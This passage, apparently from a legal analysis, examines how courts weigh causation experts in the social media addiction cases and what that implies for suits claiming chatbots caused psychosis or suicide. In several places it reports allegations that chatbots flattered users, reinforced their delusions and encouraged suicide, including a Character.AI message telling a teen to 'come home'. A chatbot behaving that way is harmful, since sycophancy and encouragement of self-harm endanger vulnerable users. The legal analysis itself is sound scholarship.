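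Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025) describes *Sargon* as similar to *Daubert*, but California's later case law is more favourable to people who sue over a new product. The judges in *Garner*, the diesel exhaust case, held that some gap between data and conclusion is inevitable when evidence is limited. They quoted an earlier warning that the "first several victims of a new toxic tort" should not lose their day in court because the medical literature is incomplete. A federal judge applying the amended rule has less room to allow for such gaps. Florida's courts, where the state's suit against OpenAI is pending, follow *Daubert* under a statute that keeps the rule's older wording.

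### The Bradford Hill factors, applied to one AI claim

Several experts in the Los Angeles social media cases used the nine factors that Austin Bradford Hill proposed in 1965 for judging whether an association is causal. Hill did not intend the factors to be added up into a score, and he wrote that none of them could prove causation alone.

The table applies them to the claim that an agreeable chatbot can worsen delusions in people who already have them.

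| Factor | Question | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How much does the exposure raise the risk? | Unknown. Nobody has compared patients who use chatbots with similar patients who don't |
| Consistency | Do different studies agree? | Case reports, hospital records and chat logs point the same way, but researchers mostly looked for cases involving a chatbot |
| Specificity | Does the harm mainly follow this exposure? | No. Delusions also worsen after lost sleep, drug use or missed medication |
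| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | Sometimes. Logs can date the conversations, but patients may chat more because they are getting worse |
| Biological gradient | Does more exposure bring more harm? | Unclear. Some severe episodes involve very heavy use, which could be a symptom |
| Plausibility | Is there a credible mechanism? | Yes. In an experiment, a flattering AI made people surer that they were right in a personal conflict |
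| Coherence | Does the claim fit what else is known? | Mostly, though a Boston psychiatrist expected a wave of patients that never came |
| Experiment | Does changing the exposure change the harm? | Untested in patients. Testers have measured only how chatbots reply |
| Analogy | Do similar exposures cause similar harm? | Probably. Psychiatrists have long described delusions that grow through contact with someone who shares them |

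The claim that chatbots worsen delusions is best supported on plausibility, coherence and analogy, which an expert can satisfy without measuring harm in anyone. It is least supported on strength and experiment, which require a comparison group. Counting the favourable factors would therefore be misleading. An expert could fairly conclude that chatbots may worsen delusions, but would have to explain why the indirect evidence is enough to conclude that they do.

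### Judge Kuhl's ruling on eleven experts

Judge Kuhl issued an 87-page ruling on the plaintiffs' general causation experts on 22 September 2025. Mekelburg (2025), in *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm*, reports that ten of the eleven may testify. The plaintiffs' victory was slightly smaller than it looks, because Kuhl individually examined and admitted the mental health opinions of only eight. The former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar may explain how features such as infinite scroll encourage excessive use, but he may not testify as an expert that social media harms mental health. Kuhl did not rule separately on Stuart Murray, who benefited when she rejected the companies' arguments against the experts as a group.

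Mekelburg also reports that Judge Kuhl barred all the experts from discussing the companies' intent but allowed them to use internal company documents to support their opinions about harm.

The companies relied heavily on *Onglyza*, the diabetes drug case. Judge Kuhl held that *Onglyza* and *Garner* apply the same principles to different facts. The *Onglyza* expert had admitted that the result of his single trial "could have been chance," and he was not qualified to analyse the animal studies he used. He had mishandled six of the nine Bradford Hill factors and had not said how he weighed them. The Los Angeles experts, by contrast, had reviewed many studies of several kinds. Gary Goldfield, for example, had searched five years of research for meta-analyses. When the companies objected that he had left out the National Academies' sceptical report, Judge Kuhl cited *Garner*, where the experts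 were free to disagree with the International Agency for Research on Cancer.

One part of Judge Kuhl's reasoning favors overconfident experts. Jean Twenge concluded that social media meets all nine Bradford Hill factors. Kuhl held that Twenge therefore did not have to explain how much weight she gave each one, since weighing matters only when some factors are in doubt. An expert who admitted that specificity was weak, because depression has many causes, would have had more to explain.

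**Combined harms.** The companies objected that Goldfield and another expert, Ramin Mojtabai, had applied the Bradford Hill factors to many mental health problems at once. They cited a 2023 federal ruling on claims that taking acetaminophen (Tylenol) in pregnancy caused autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The plaintiffs' experts in that case had analysed the two conditions together with other developmental disorders. The judge found that this "obscured instead of informing the inquiry on causation," and she excluded the experts.

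In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's decision, Judge Kuhl declined to follow that ruling because it applied federal law, the experts' analysis in that case had other defects, and the plaintiffs there claimed two distinct disorders on which there was little research. The social media plaintiffs, by contrast, allege a wide range of emotional harm. She also regarded the companies' complaint as an attack on the experts' conclusions, not their method.

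Her last point is unconvincing because choosing which outcomes to combine is part of the method. If anxiety and eating disorders are combined, an effect on anxiety alone could be mistaken for evidence about eating disorders. Twenge defended grouping the harms by saying they are "highly correlated with each other," but correlated outcomes can have different causes. For example, taller adults tend to weigh more, but overeating increases their weight and not their height.

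In *Expert Report of Anna Lembke* (2025), Lembke, an addiction psychiatrist at Stanford, described social media addiction as an accepted and validated psychiatric condition. She conceded that neither the DSM-5 (the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual) nor its international counterpart lists it. Judge Kuhl held that an expert may still testify that a condition exists when the DSM omits it.

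That is reasonable, since manuals take years to recognise new conditions. But an unlisted condition needs clear criteria. Lembke summarised hers as control, compulsion, craving and consequences. When a lawyer asked whether someone who became irritable after missing a run was addicted to running, she said no, because there was no sign of compulsive use or harmful consequences. Her answer helped her case by showing that her criteria can rule people out. An expert on "AI psychosis" should be ready for a similar question.

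Lembke had no study measuring how much dopamine people release while using social media. She reasoned from research on other addictive substances and behaviours, and Judge Kuhl accepted the analogy. By the same approach, Irwin's lawyers could probably present their dopamine theory too, though admitting the theory would not strengthen the evidence for its first step.

Judge Kuhl held that contradictions between an expert's past and present views mostly concern bias, which lawyers can expose in cross-examination. In a 2019 editorial, Dimitri Christakis, a paediatrician who edits *JAMA Pediatrics*, wrote that "content drives any observed effects." He now testifies that design features cause harm. Judge Kuhl read the earlier remark as a complaint about studies that measure only time spent on devices. But liability depends on whether content or design causes the harm, so the companies can fairly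 ask him what changed his mind.

Eva Telzer, whose statements about brain imaging the companies also challenged, co-wrote a 2025 article that called the associations between adolescents' social media use and well-being "inconclusive." Her point about newer research explains her older remarks better than it explains this article, which came out the same year she testified. But Judge Kuhl pointed out that the article had five authors and may not have been based on the same evidence as her testimony.

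The companies' lawyers damaged their own argument by misquoting the experts. They quoted Telzer as saying things in a YouTube video that she had not said in it, and Judge Kuhl wrote that such errors did not "inspire confidence" in their credibility.

The plaintiffs wanted Lotte Rubæk, a Danish psychologist, to testify that the design of social media can cause self-harm. She has more than 18 years' experience in mental health, leads a team that treats young people who harm themselves, and sat on Meta's expert advisory board on suicide and self-injury. Judge Kuhl excluded her as a general causation expert because she had not reviewed the literature systematically or explained how her observations of patients led to a conclusion about features such as notifications.

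This is the part of the ruling that matters most for the chatbot cases, where many of the best-informed witnesses are clinicians. Judge Kuhl distinguished between diagnosing a patient, including what contributed to that patient's injury, and showing what a product can do to people in general. Under that distinction, Irwin's psychiatrist may be able to testify about Irwin but could not rely on that diagnosis to testify about chatbots in general. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who measured how often ChatGPT agreed with Allan Brooks, is in a similar position to Béjar. He could explain how ChatGPT behaved but probably not how it affected Brooks's mind.

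Judge Kuhl also repeatedly rejected challenges because the companies had "failed to show" that an expert was unreliable. But for Rubæk, who had written no report, she said the plaintiffs had to show that the witness was qualified and her method reliable. In federal court, the side offering the expert always has that burden. This difference could change the result on questions such as whether an expert may treat Snapchat, YouTube and Instagram as one exposure. Judge Kuhl allowed it partly because the companies had offered little evidence of how their platforms differed.

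### Do studies that ignore content point to design?

Because of Section 230, the plaintiffs need evidence that design features contributed to their injuries. Most studies of social media do not record what participants saw. Judge Kuhl wrote that an expert's reliance on such studies "tends to suggest" that the harms do not depend on content and therefore come from design features that the platforms share.

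The inference is wrong, because researchers who don't measure content have not ruled it out as the cause. Suppose 8 percent of teenagers who don't use an app are depressed. Of those who do use it, 30 percent see posts that promote extreme dieting, and 20 percent of that group are depressed. The other users have the same rate of depression as non-users. Overall, 11.6 percent of users are depressed, a relative risk of 1.45. Researchers who ignored content would find this increase even if the dieting posts caused all of it.

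The study of Facebook's arrival at American colleges, for example, did not record which posts students saw. On Judge Kuhl's reasoning, its result should therefore point to Facebook's design, but the researchers attribute it to students comparing themselves with their peers.

A study would support her inference if it measured what people viewed and found similar harm regardless of the content. In a stronger study, researchers would show everyone the same posts and vary the features. When the companies' lawyers asked Kara Bagot, a psychiatrist testifying for the plaintiffs, whether she knew of such a study, she could not name one, "mainly because the content is sort of intertwined with the features." She has a point, because if an algorithm keeps sending dieting posts to a girl who never searched for them, her injury comes from both the posts and the algorithm.

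Judge Kuhl's decision to admit the experts does not depend on this inference. As she explained, the plaintiffs don't have to show that content played no part, only that design was a substantial factor. Some experts also had evidence about particular features. Drew Cingel, who studies children and media, cited research linking editing one's own photos to poorer body image. But an expert who relies only on studies of overall use cannot say how much of the harm, if any, comes from design.

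Researchers can isolate individual features more easily in chatbots. In the trial of five versions of Meta's Llama model, they varied the model's warmth and measured how attached people became. A plaintiff who blames warmth for attachment can therefore cite the kind of experiment that Bagot could not name. The company could still reply, as it could about flattery, that the claim is really about speech.

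### The federal orders

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers oversees the parallel federal cases, which are grouped as multidistrict litigation. In December 2025 the companies argued that the plaintiffs' general causation experts had ignored her "feature-by-feature" rulings, according to MLex's *Social media companies argue for excluding experts in US social media suit* (2025). She had distinguished between the platforms' features, so a study of Instagram as a whole might provide little evidence about the features still at issue.

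She admitted much of the testimony anyway. Hollingsworth LLP's *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026) describes an article in which three of the firm's lawyers argue that this was the kind of error the 2023 amendment was meant to stop. They say some judges still let jurors decide whether an expert is reliable. They contrast her decision with two others, one involving the gun maker Sig Sauer and one the blood pressure drug valsartan, in which judges excluded experts after examining how they had applied their methods.

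Hollingsworth's article offers guidance to defence lawyers, so it is not neutral, but it is right that a judge cannot answer a serious objection about missing data just by saying that the other side may cross-examine. A judge who finds an expert's method reliable can, however, leave the remaining doubts to the jury. The criticism is justified only if Judge Gonzalez Rogers did not first find the method reliable.

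On 30 March 2026, Judge Gonzalez Rogers excluded three opinions by two of the defendant companies' own experts. The first federal trial was due to be a test case brought by the school district of Breathitt County, Kentucky, and she had already ruled in *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that it could go ahead. Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that the companies could not present expert testimony that social media isn't harmful for children.

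Excluding an expert's opinion that social media is harmless does not establish that it is harmful, and the companies may still be able to argue that the plaintiffs' evidence is weak. An expert can point to flaws in existing studies to argue that they fail to show harm. To say that a product is not harmful, however, the expert needs studies precise enough to rule out any harm large enough to matter, and much of the research on teenagers is not that precise.

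The ruling never affected a verdict, because the companies settled with the district for $27 million, as Bloomberg's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord* reports.

Her other decisions also mostly let experts testify. In February she refused to exclude six experts on disruption and costs in schools (Eslinger, 2026, *Social Media Cos. Can't Nix Experts In Schools' Health Trial*). In the states' case against Meta, she limited the testimony of Mary Catherine Wirth, one of the company's experts (MLex), and in July she refused to exclude the states' expert on damages (Law360, *In re: Social Media Adolescent Addiction*).

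### What a chatbot plaintiff should expect

No court appears to have ruled yet on causation experts in a chatbot case, and some of these suits are still at an earlier stage. In one over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the claims, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

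The acetaminophen ruling may be a better guide to the chatbot cases than Judge Kuhl's. She could distinguish it because the social media plaintiffs claim many overlapping kinds of distress, whereas Irwin claims a psychotic illness and several families claim a suicide. An expert who shows that chatbots harm "mental health" in general would not have shown that they cause psychosis or suicide. The acetaminophen plaintiffs appealed to the Second Circuit, so anyone citing the exclusion should check the outcome. Whatever the outcome, using a broad analysis to support a claim about a specific illness would still be a problem.

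A federal judge in San Francisco is handling similar claims that heavy metals in baby food cause autism and ADHD. In March 2026 the judge excluded some of the general causation experts' opinions, according to Mealey's *Causation Experts Limited In MDL Alleging Toxins In Baby Food Leads To ASD/ADHD* (2026). Judges can rule on each opinion separately and may admit some after rejecting others. An expert on chatbots would therefore be wise to give separate opinions on delusions, suicide and dependence, each with its own evidence.

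*Garner* gives limited help to plaintiffs whose injury is new to science. One expert in that case estimated between 2,864 and 3,875 extra cases of cancer of any type per million people with the father's exposure. The court excused the lack of a study on one particular cancer. An expert who testified that chatbots cause psychosis would have no comparable estimate for any psychiatric illness, and would be asking the court to excuse a much larger gap in the evidence.

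The outcome will therefore probably vary by opinion. A California judge could reasonably admit a psychiatrist's opinion that chatbots can worsen existing delusions if the psychiatrist had reviewed all the research, including the studies that found no harm. A federal judge might not, because nobody has measured how often this happens. The opinion that chatbots make healthy people psychotic rests on a few case reports, so a federal judge should probably exclude it, and even in California the decision would be close. An opinion that a warmer chatbot increases attachment should be admissible in either court, though attachment alone is not an injury.

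OpenAI's experts will face the same shortage of research. They could safely testify that no study has shown that ChatGPT causes psychosis. If they testified that ChatGPT does not cause psychosis, the plaintiffs could ask which study was large enough to detect an effect.

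## Deciding whether a product harmed a particular person

An expert who persuades a jury that social media can cause depression has established only general causation. The jurors still have to decide whether social media caused the plaintiff's depression, and some teenagers would have become depressed without using it.

### The probability of causation

Population studies are one way to estimate how likely it is that a product harmed a particular person. In the worked example from the screen-time dispute, 11.9 percent of heavy users and 8.1 percent of other teenagers are depressed, a relative risk of 1.47. Among 1,000 heavy users, 119 are depressed. If heavy use causes the whole difference, 81 of them would have been depressed anyway and the other 38 are depressed because of heavy use. The chance that heavy use caused the depression of a randomly chosen person among the 119 is therefore 32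 percent.

Epidemiologists call this the probability of causation. For every case that would have happened anyway, the exposed group has RR cases, where RR is the relative risk, and RR − 1 of them are extra:

> probability of causation = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

Among people exposed to a product, the cases beyond those expected without it make up more than half of the total only when the relative risk exceeds 2. Some American courts have therefore treated 2 as a threshold for meeting the civil standard of proof, "more likely than not". When *Daubert* returned to a federal appeals court in 1995, the judges required the parents to show that a morning-sickness drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects. They accepted that a plaintiff could combine a lower relative risk with other evidence about their own case.

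The relative risks calculated earlier from the variance figures are all below 2. The highest, 1.80, gives a probability of 44 percent. An expert who treated an odds ratio as a relative risk could seem to pass the threshold. The girls with the highest social media use in Singh's study had 3.13 times the odds of low well-being, and putting 3.13 into the formula gives 68 percent. But if 40 percent of the moderate users had low well-being, that odds ratio corresponds to a relative risk of about 1.7 and a probability of 41 percent.

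The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins object that the formula can understate causation because it leaves out cases that an exposure brings forward. Suppose that by age 18, depression has affected 100 of 1,000 light users and 147 of 1,000 heavy users. The formula attributes 47 of the 147 cases to heavy use. But heavy use might also have made another 60 cases begin at 14 instead of 17. It would then have contributed to 107 of the 147 cases, or 73 percent, and the relative risk at 18 would still be 1.47. The formula also understates causation if heavy use prevents some cases while causing others, because the extra cases equal those caused minus those prevented.

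If the study is unbiased, Greenland and Robins are right that 32 percent is a minimum. But if some teenagers use social media heavily because they are depressed, the true probability could be lower. A court that accepted the argument about timing might award damages only for the extra years of illness.

The 32 percent is also an average. Suppose heavy use harms only a vulnerable tenth of heavy users and raises that group's rate of depression from 8 to 46 percent. The overall relative risk is again about 1.47, but the probability of causation is 83 percent for a depressed member of the vulnerable group and zero for other depressed heavy users. A plaintiff could use this to meet the threshold if researchers had identified the vulnerable group in advance. Without such research, an expert who places the plaintiff in that group is guessing.

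For chatbots, there is no reliable relative risk for psychosis or suicide to put into the formula.

### Contributing causes and rival causes

California's standard jury instructions define a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. The instructions usually add that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. A plaintiff who would have been just as depressed without Instagram should therefore lose, even if she used it heavily.

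The test differs most from the formula when a harm is a matter of degree. A relative risk is calculated by counting people on either side of a cut-off. A girl who would have been mildly depressed without social media and is severely depressed with it counts as one case either way. Her worsening therefore doesn't raise the relative risk, but a jury can still compensate her for it.

Experts on specific causation usually list the plausible causes of the plaintiff's illness and discard those that don't fit. Ruling out other causes can raise the probability that the product caused the illness. Of the 100 depressed heavy users in the example, heavy use accounts for 32. Suppose that known causes such as bullying or a family history of depression explain 40 of the other 68, and that none of the 32 had any of these causes. For a plaintiff who also had none of them, the probability rises from 32 percent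 to 32 in 60, or 53 percent. If known causes explain only 20 of the 68, it rises to just 40 percent.

An expert can identify a product as the cause by ruling out alternatives only if evidence has already shown that the product can cause that kind of harm (general causation). This method is also weak when many cases of an illness have no known cause, because the expert can't rule out an unidentified cause. California courts are fairly lenient about how many alternatives an expert must rule out. In *Cooper v. Takeda* (2015), a case about a diabetes drug and bladder cancer, an appeals court held that an expert needs to rule out only the alternatives that substantial evidence supports.

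An apparent rival cause may also be part of how the product caused harm. Jacob Irwin went days without sleep before his breakdown. If he couldn't sleep because he was already manic, the insomnia is evidence against ChatGPT having caused the breakdown. If he stayed awake because the conversations absorbed him, the chatbot may have harmed him through lost sleep.

In April 2026 Judge Kuhl let jurors in one of the Los Angeles cases hear evidence of alternative causes, such as sexual assault, according to Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026). Such evidence is painful for a plaintiff, but a jury can't judge causation fairly without it. An assault might fully explain a girl's depression, or it might have made her more vulnerable to what happened to her online. If it made her more vulnerable, she could still win under the substantial factor test.

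### The verdict for K.G.M.

The first individual trial in the Los Angeles litigation ended in March 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., blamed a childhood addiction to social media for making her mental health problems worse. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, which left Meta and Google's YouTube as defendants.

The previous November, the Los Angeles County Superior Court (2025) refused to end the case without a trial, and its ruling describes much of her evidence. K.G.M. had testified that infinite scroll harmed her, that YouTube's autoplay feature contributed to her addiction, and that social media contributed to her anxiety and depression. She also relied on the psychiatrist Kara Bagot, who concluded that such features could cause harms like hers. K.G.M.'s mother said she learned of the dangers from the television programme *60 Minutes*, long after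 her daughter began using the apps. She said she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known earlier.

K.G.M. could describe how she used the apps and how she felt, but she could not observe how she would have fared without them. Her mother's account has the same weakness, because she was guessing about a past decision after learning how things turned out. Bagot's opinion about what the features can do was evidence of general causation. The case for specific causation in the ruling therefore depends heavily on K.G.M.'s view of what made her ill.

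Meta argued that harmful content was to blame, and pointed out that K.G.M. used Instagram rather than Facebook because she preferred the content there. Judge Kuhl replied that K.G.M.'s reason for starting did not settle what affected her continued use. At the trial, YouTube's lawyers argued that YouTube is not a social media platform, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). After the verdict, a Meta spokesperson said that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app." The law did not require K.G.M. to show that one app was the only cause, although the comment is reasonable about teenagers in general.

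K.G.M. claimed negligence and negligent failure to warn. For the first claim, jurors had to decide whether each company was negligent and whether its negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. The second also depended on whether a warning would have prevented or reduced the harm. Meta said it would not have, since K.G.M. never read Instagram's terms of service, but her expert on warnings had in mind a large, prominent warning.

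The jury found that both companies' negligence was a substantial factor. On 25 March it awarded $3 million in compensation, with Meta to pay 70 percent and YouTube 30 percent, according to *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026). Jurors found that the companies had acted with malice, and after hearing more evidence they added $3 million in punitive damages. In total, Meta owed $4.2 million and Google $1.8 million.

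An expert should not cite the verdict as proof that infinite scroll causes depression. The 70 and 30 percent shares divide the damages between the two companies and do not measure how much of the plaintiff's illness either one caused. Half of the $6 million is punitive damages for the companies' conduct. The negligence finding does not identify a harmful feature. Before the trial, Meta asked Judge Kuhl to rule on 20 separate injuries, features and warnings, but she refused because California procedure lets a judge dispose of only whole claims at that stage.

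Both companies asked Judge Kuhl to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. YouTube's lawyers argued that likes, notifications and curated feeds are forms of speech, and that there was too little evidence that YouTube believed it was harming young people. She rejected the requests on 9 June, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports. Her refusal only modestly supports the jury's view of causation. A California judge may reweigh the evidence when a party seeks a new trial on the ground that the evidence was insufficient, but she should grant one only if the jury clearly should have decided differently.

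Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame for social media addiction* (2026), and YouTube followed on 13 July. Neither company gave its arguments in its notice. If the appeal court reverses the verdict because the features count as speech, it will not have decided whether they harmed K.G.M.

### No second verdict

By August, the same proceeding included more than 3,300 individual cases. The plaintiff in the next test case, a teenage boy, settled with YouTube, TikTok and Snap, then dropped his claims against Meta days before the trial was due to start on 27 July, according to The Straits Times' *US teenager drops suit against Meta in social media addiction case* (2026). His lawyers said he wanted to focus on his recovery and avoid a long trial.

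In August a 15-year-old from New Jersey, P.M-Y., dropped her claims against Meta, Google and Snap after settling with TikTok. The three companies said they had paid her nothing, according to Claims Journal's *Teen Drops Lawsuit Against Meta, Google and Snap Ahead of Trial* (2026). Meta said that she had a serious mental health condition before she used social media and that many of the other cases "fit the same pattern."

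Two more plaintiffs, an 18-year-old from Mississippi and a 16-year-old girl, reached jury selection in late October. *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026) reports that the 18-year-old settled with Meta during jury selection. Snap, the last defendant, settled with both by 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). The plaintiffs had blamed the platforms for depression, anxiety and eating disorders.

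These outcomes are weak evidence about causation. A company may settle a weak claim to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial. A teenager whose claim is strong may still drop it to avoid being cross-examined about a painful period of her life. K.G.M.'s win is also a single result, and it would have had a 20 percent chance of happening even if only one jury in five would side with plaintiffs like her.

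### *Garcia* and the suits against OpenAI

Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in October 2024. On 21 May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead, including the claims for wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

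Judge Conway treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app," according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The defendants had argued that the First Amendment protects what chatbots write. She was "not prepared" to hold that the output is speech "at this stage," though she let the company invoke its users' right to receive it, according to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment website. Her distinction between defects and ideas will be hard to apply to a claim about a chatbot's flattery or encouragement.

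Judge Conway's ruling is often useful to plaintiffs' lawyers, but it is not evidence that a chatbot caused a death, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. For example, Google employees had allegedly worried in 2021 that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a chatbot's text, and Conway held that this could support an inference that Google knew the product was defective. The law professor Eric Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that she could not consider, at that stage, any evidence of what Google did about the problem afterwards.

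Garcia never had to prove causation. The Associated Press (2026) reports that in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case, along with suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on terms the court documents did not disclose. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties had 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case. In February a law firm was still claiming a share of the "pending" settlement, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

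Character.AI now looks unlikely to face trial soon. The company announced in October that it had filed for bankruptcy and was seeking a buyer (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). A bankruptcy filing normally halts private lawsuits against the company, so anyone with an unsettled claim has more reason to pursue Google.

Most of the open questions will therefore be left to the suits against OpenAI. On 16 October, Tech Justice Law announced three more, which it expects to join the coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. In one, the lawyers for Mathias Habib's family allege that ChatGPT led him into three months of philosophical conversations before his suicide, and that the police found no family or emotional cause. In the others, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that months of conversation with ChatGPT made them psychotic. Hill had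 wanted to communicate with someone who had died, and Works had wanted a reliable source of information.

The Habib family's case is an argument by elimination. It would be stronger if the police had looked at the teenager's messages to friends, school records and searches as well as interviewing his family, because suicidal teenagers often hide their distress. Hill's account raises a different problem, which is that bereavement might have made her more vulnerable to a chatbot or might have led to her illness without one.

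OpenAI disputes specific causation in the Raine case and foreseeability in the case over the Florida State University shooting. No suit alleging that a chatbot caused a psychological injury appears to have reached a verdict or a final judgment on causation.

### What chat logs can and cannot prove

Plaintiffs in the chatbot cases have a major advantage over K.G.M. because chat logs record what a person wrote, what the chatbot answered and when, as well as how much the person used the product. The logs also show whether the person or the chatbot first mentioned suicide.

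Logs are most useful for checking the order of events. If Irwin's messages already showed grandiose beliefs and sleepless nights before ChatGPT praised his ideas, the defence would have a good argument that mania came first. If his confidence rose only after the praise, his case would be stronger. Timestamps can also show roughly when he slept, which few patients remember accurately after a breakdown.

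Either side can mislead a jury by quoting selectively. If a chatbot behaved well in 99 percent of 20,000 replies, a plaintiff could still fill a complaint with the 200 bad ones. OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals to help in the Raine case has a similar flaw, since a referral does not cancel out a later reply that encouraged suicide. Experts should therefore examine the whole log, or a random sample of it, and have the messages scored by raters who don't know which side hired them.

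Timing alone proves little about whether a chatbot harmed a heavy user. Allan Brooks allegedly spent most of his waking hours on ChatGPT, so almost anything he did would have followed a message from it within minutes or hours. According to Tech Justice Law Project, Sewell died immediately after a Character.AI character told him to "come home" to her. That message is important evidence because of its content.

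A chat log cannot show what the person would have done without the chatbot. A suicidal teenager might have told a friend, found similar material on a website, or kept the thoughts to himself and died anyway. The log also leaves out anything the user did not type, such as quarrels at home or drug use. Some users are role-playing or testing the system, so even a direct statement of intent can be ambiguous.

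Running the plaintiff's messages through a safer version of the model can show that it would have answered a particular message differently. But the plaintiff would probably then have written something else, so the later messages in the log can't be used to test how the conversation would have continued. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the plaintiff would have stayed well, though it is good evidence that the company could have built a better product.

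Better evidence of how the person would have fared without the chatbot would come from outside the chat log. Lawyers could ask how the person coped with earlier crises, whether they had sought help before, and what happened when they lost access to the chatbot for a few days. If their delusions faded whenever they lost access and returned when they regained it, the case for causation would be much stronger. Even then, a jury should consider whether the person had started medication or caught up on sleep around the same time.

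Usage records are also appearing in the social media cases. In July 2026, Judge Kuhl let Snap and Meta use newly produced data from a plaintiff's accounts but barred part of an expert's late analysis because it went beyond the new data, according to Daily Journal's *Judge narrows expert testimony ahead of second social media bellwether trial* (2026). Chatbot plaintiffs will need the complete records early enough for their own experts to study them.

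### Earlier illness and suicide

A plaintiff who was already ill can still win. Under American law, a company that worsens a vulnerable user's illness is generally liable for the worsening, even if a healthier user would have been unharmed, but not for the illness that was already there. Meta's statement about P.M-Y.'s earlier condition would therefore not have defeated her claim by itself, though it could have greatly reduced any damages.

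Earlier illness can also change the probability of causation, depending on how the risks combine. Suppose again that heavy use raises the yearly rate of psychosis among healthy people from 2 to 3 in 10,000. The probability of causation for a healthy user who becomes psychotic is then 33 percent. Suppose also that 20 percent of people who have been psychotic before relapse each year without a chatbot. If heavy use multiplies their risk by 1.5 too, 30 percent will relapse, and the probability of causation is still 33 percent. If heavy use instead adds the same 1 in 10,000 to their risk, the probability of causation falls to about 0.05 percent. Researchers don't know which pattern is closer to the truth, so neither side's expert can treat a psychiatric history as decisive.

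Courts traditionally treated suicide as an intervening act, a deliberate choice that breaks the causal link between a defendant's negligence and the death. California allows an exception if the negligence caused a mental condition in which the person could not resist the impulse. This exception may help a family who can show that a chatbot made someone psychotic. It fits less well if a family alleges, as Habib's does, that a chatbot persuaded a lucid teenager with arguments.

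Another exception covers defendants with a special duty to prevent suicide, such as a psychiatric hospital. OpenAI can cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which California's Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. The company can argue that if pastors who knew the man had no such duty, neither does the maker of a general-purpose chatbot.

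Families can answer that *Nally* concerned a failure to refer someone for help, and that they reject that description of what ChatGPT did. Tech Justice Law's new suits allege deliberate aid and encouragement of suicide, a crime in California. It will be hard to prove that a company acted deliberately when its product wrote the words. But under the ordinary negligence claim, a log in which the chatbot discouraged a boy from telling his parents would distinguish the case from *Nally* and make it harder to call his death an independent choice.

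## What states and school districts have to prove

A state that sues on behalf of the public does not have to prove what made any particular person ill. State attorneys general mostly rely on three kinds of claim. The table uses the Florida Attorney General's Office's descriptions from its complaint against OpenAI, though the wording varies between states.

| | Deception | Unfairness | Public nuisance |
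|---|---|---|---|
| Main element | A statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer | A practice that substantially injures consumers | An annoyance to the community or harm to public health |
| Further conditions | The consumer is worse off for it | The injury outweighs the benefits, and consumers could not reasonably avoid it | The company's conduct was unreasonable |
| Causal question | Would the truth have mattered to a reasonable consumer? | Does the practice injure consumers as a group? | Did the company contribute to a problem across the community? |
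| Is mental harm essential? | Only if the company misled people about it | No, if the state proves another injury | No, if the state proves another public harm, such as violence |

Deception claims require the least psychological evidence. If a company advertises that its chatbot alerts parents whenever a teenager mentions suicide, and tests show that it often fails to, the advertisement is misleading whether or not any child was harmed. Common Sense Media's tests of ChatGPT's teen mode would therefore be direct evidence of whether OpenAI kept any promise it made about such alerts.

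If a company makes a broader promise, such as that its product is safe for teenagers, the state again needs some scientific evidence. It has to show a risk that a reasonable parent would want to know about, which is still easier than proving an injury. A company that tells parents there is no sign of harm when its own researchers have found signs of it may have misled them, even if the research was weak.

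### New Mexico's two trials

New Mexico won both its deception and nuisance claims against Meta. In the first trial, which ended on 24 March 2026, jurors found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience, according to PBS News' *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*. Meta's lawyers said the company discloses risks and tries to remove harmful content.

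Jurors had to count violations to set the penalty. The judge told them to count the people under 18 who used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the "alleged risks," or who would have stayed away if it had. They counted 75,000 and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million, according to New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

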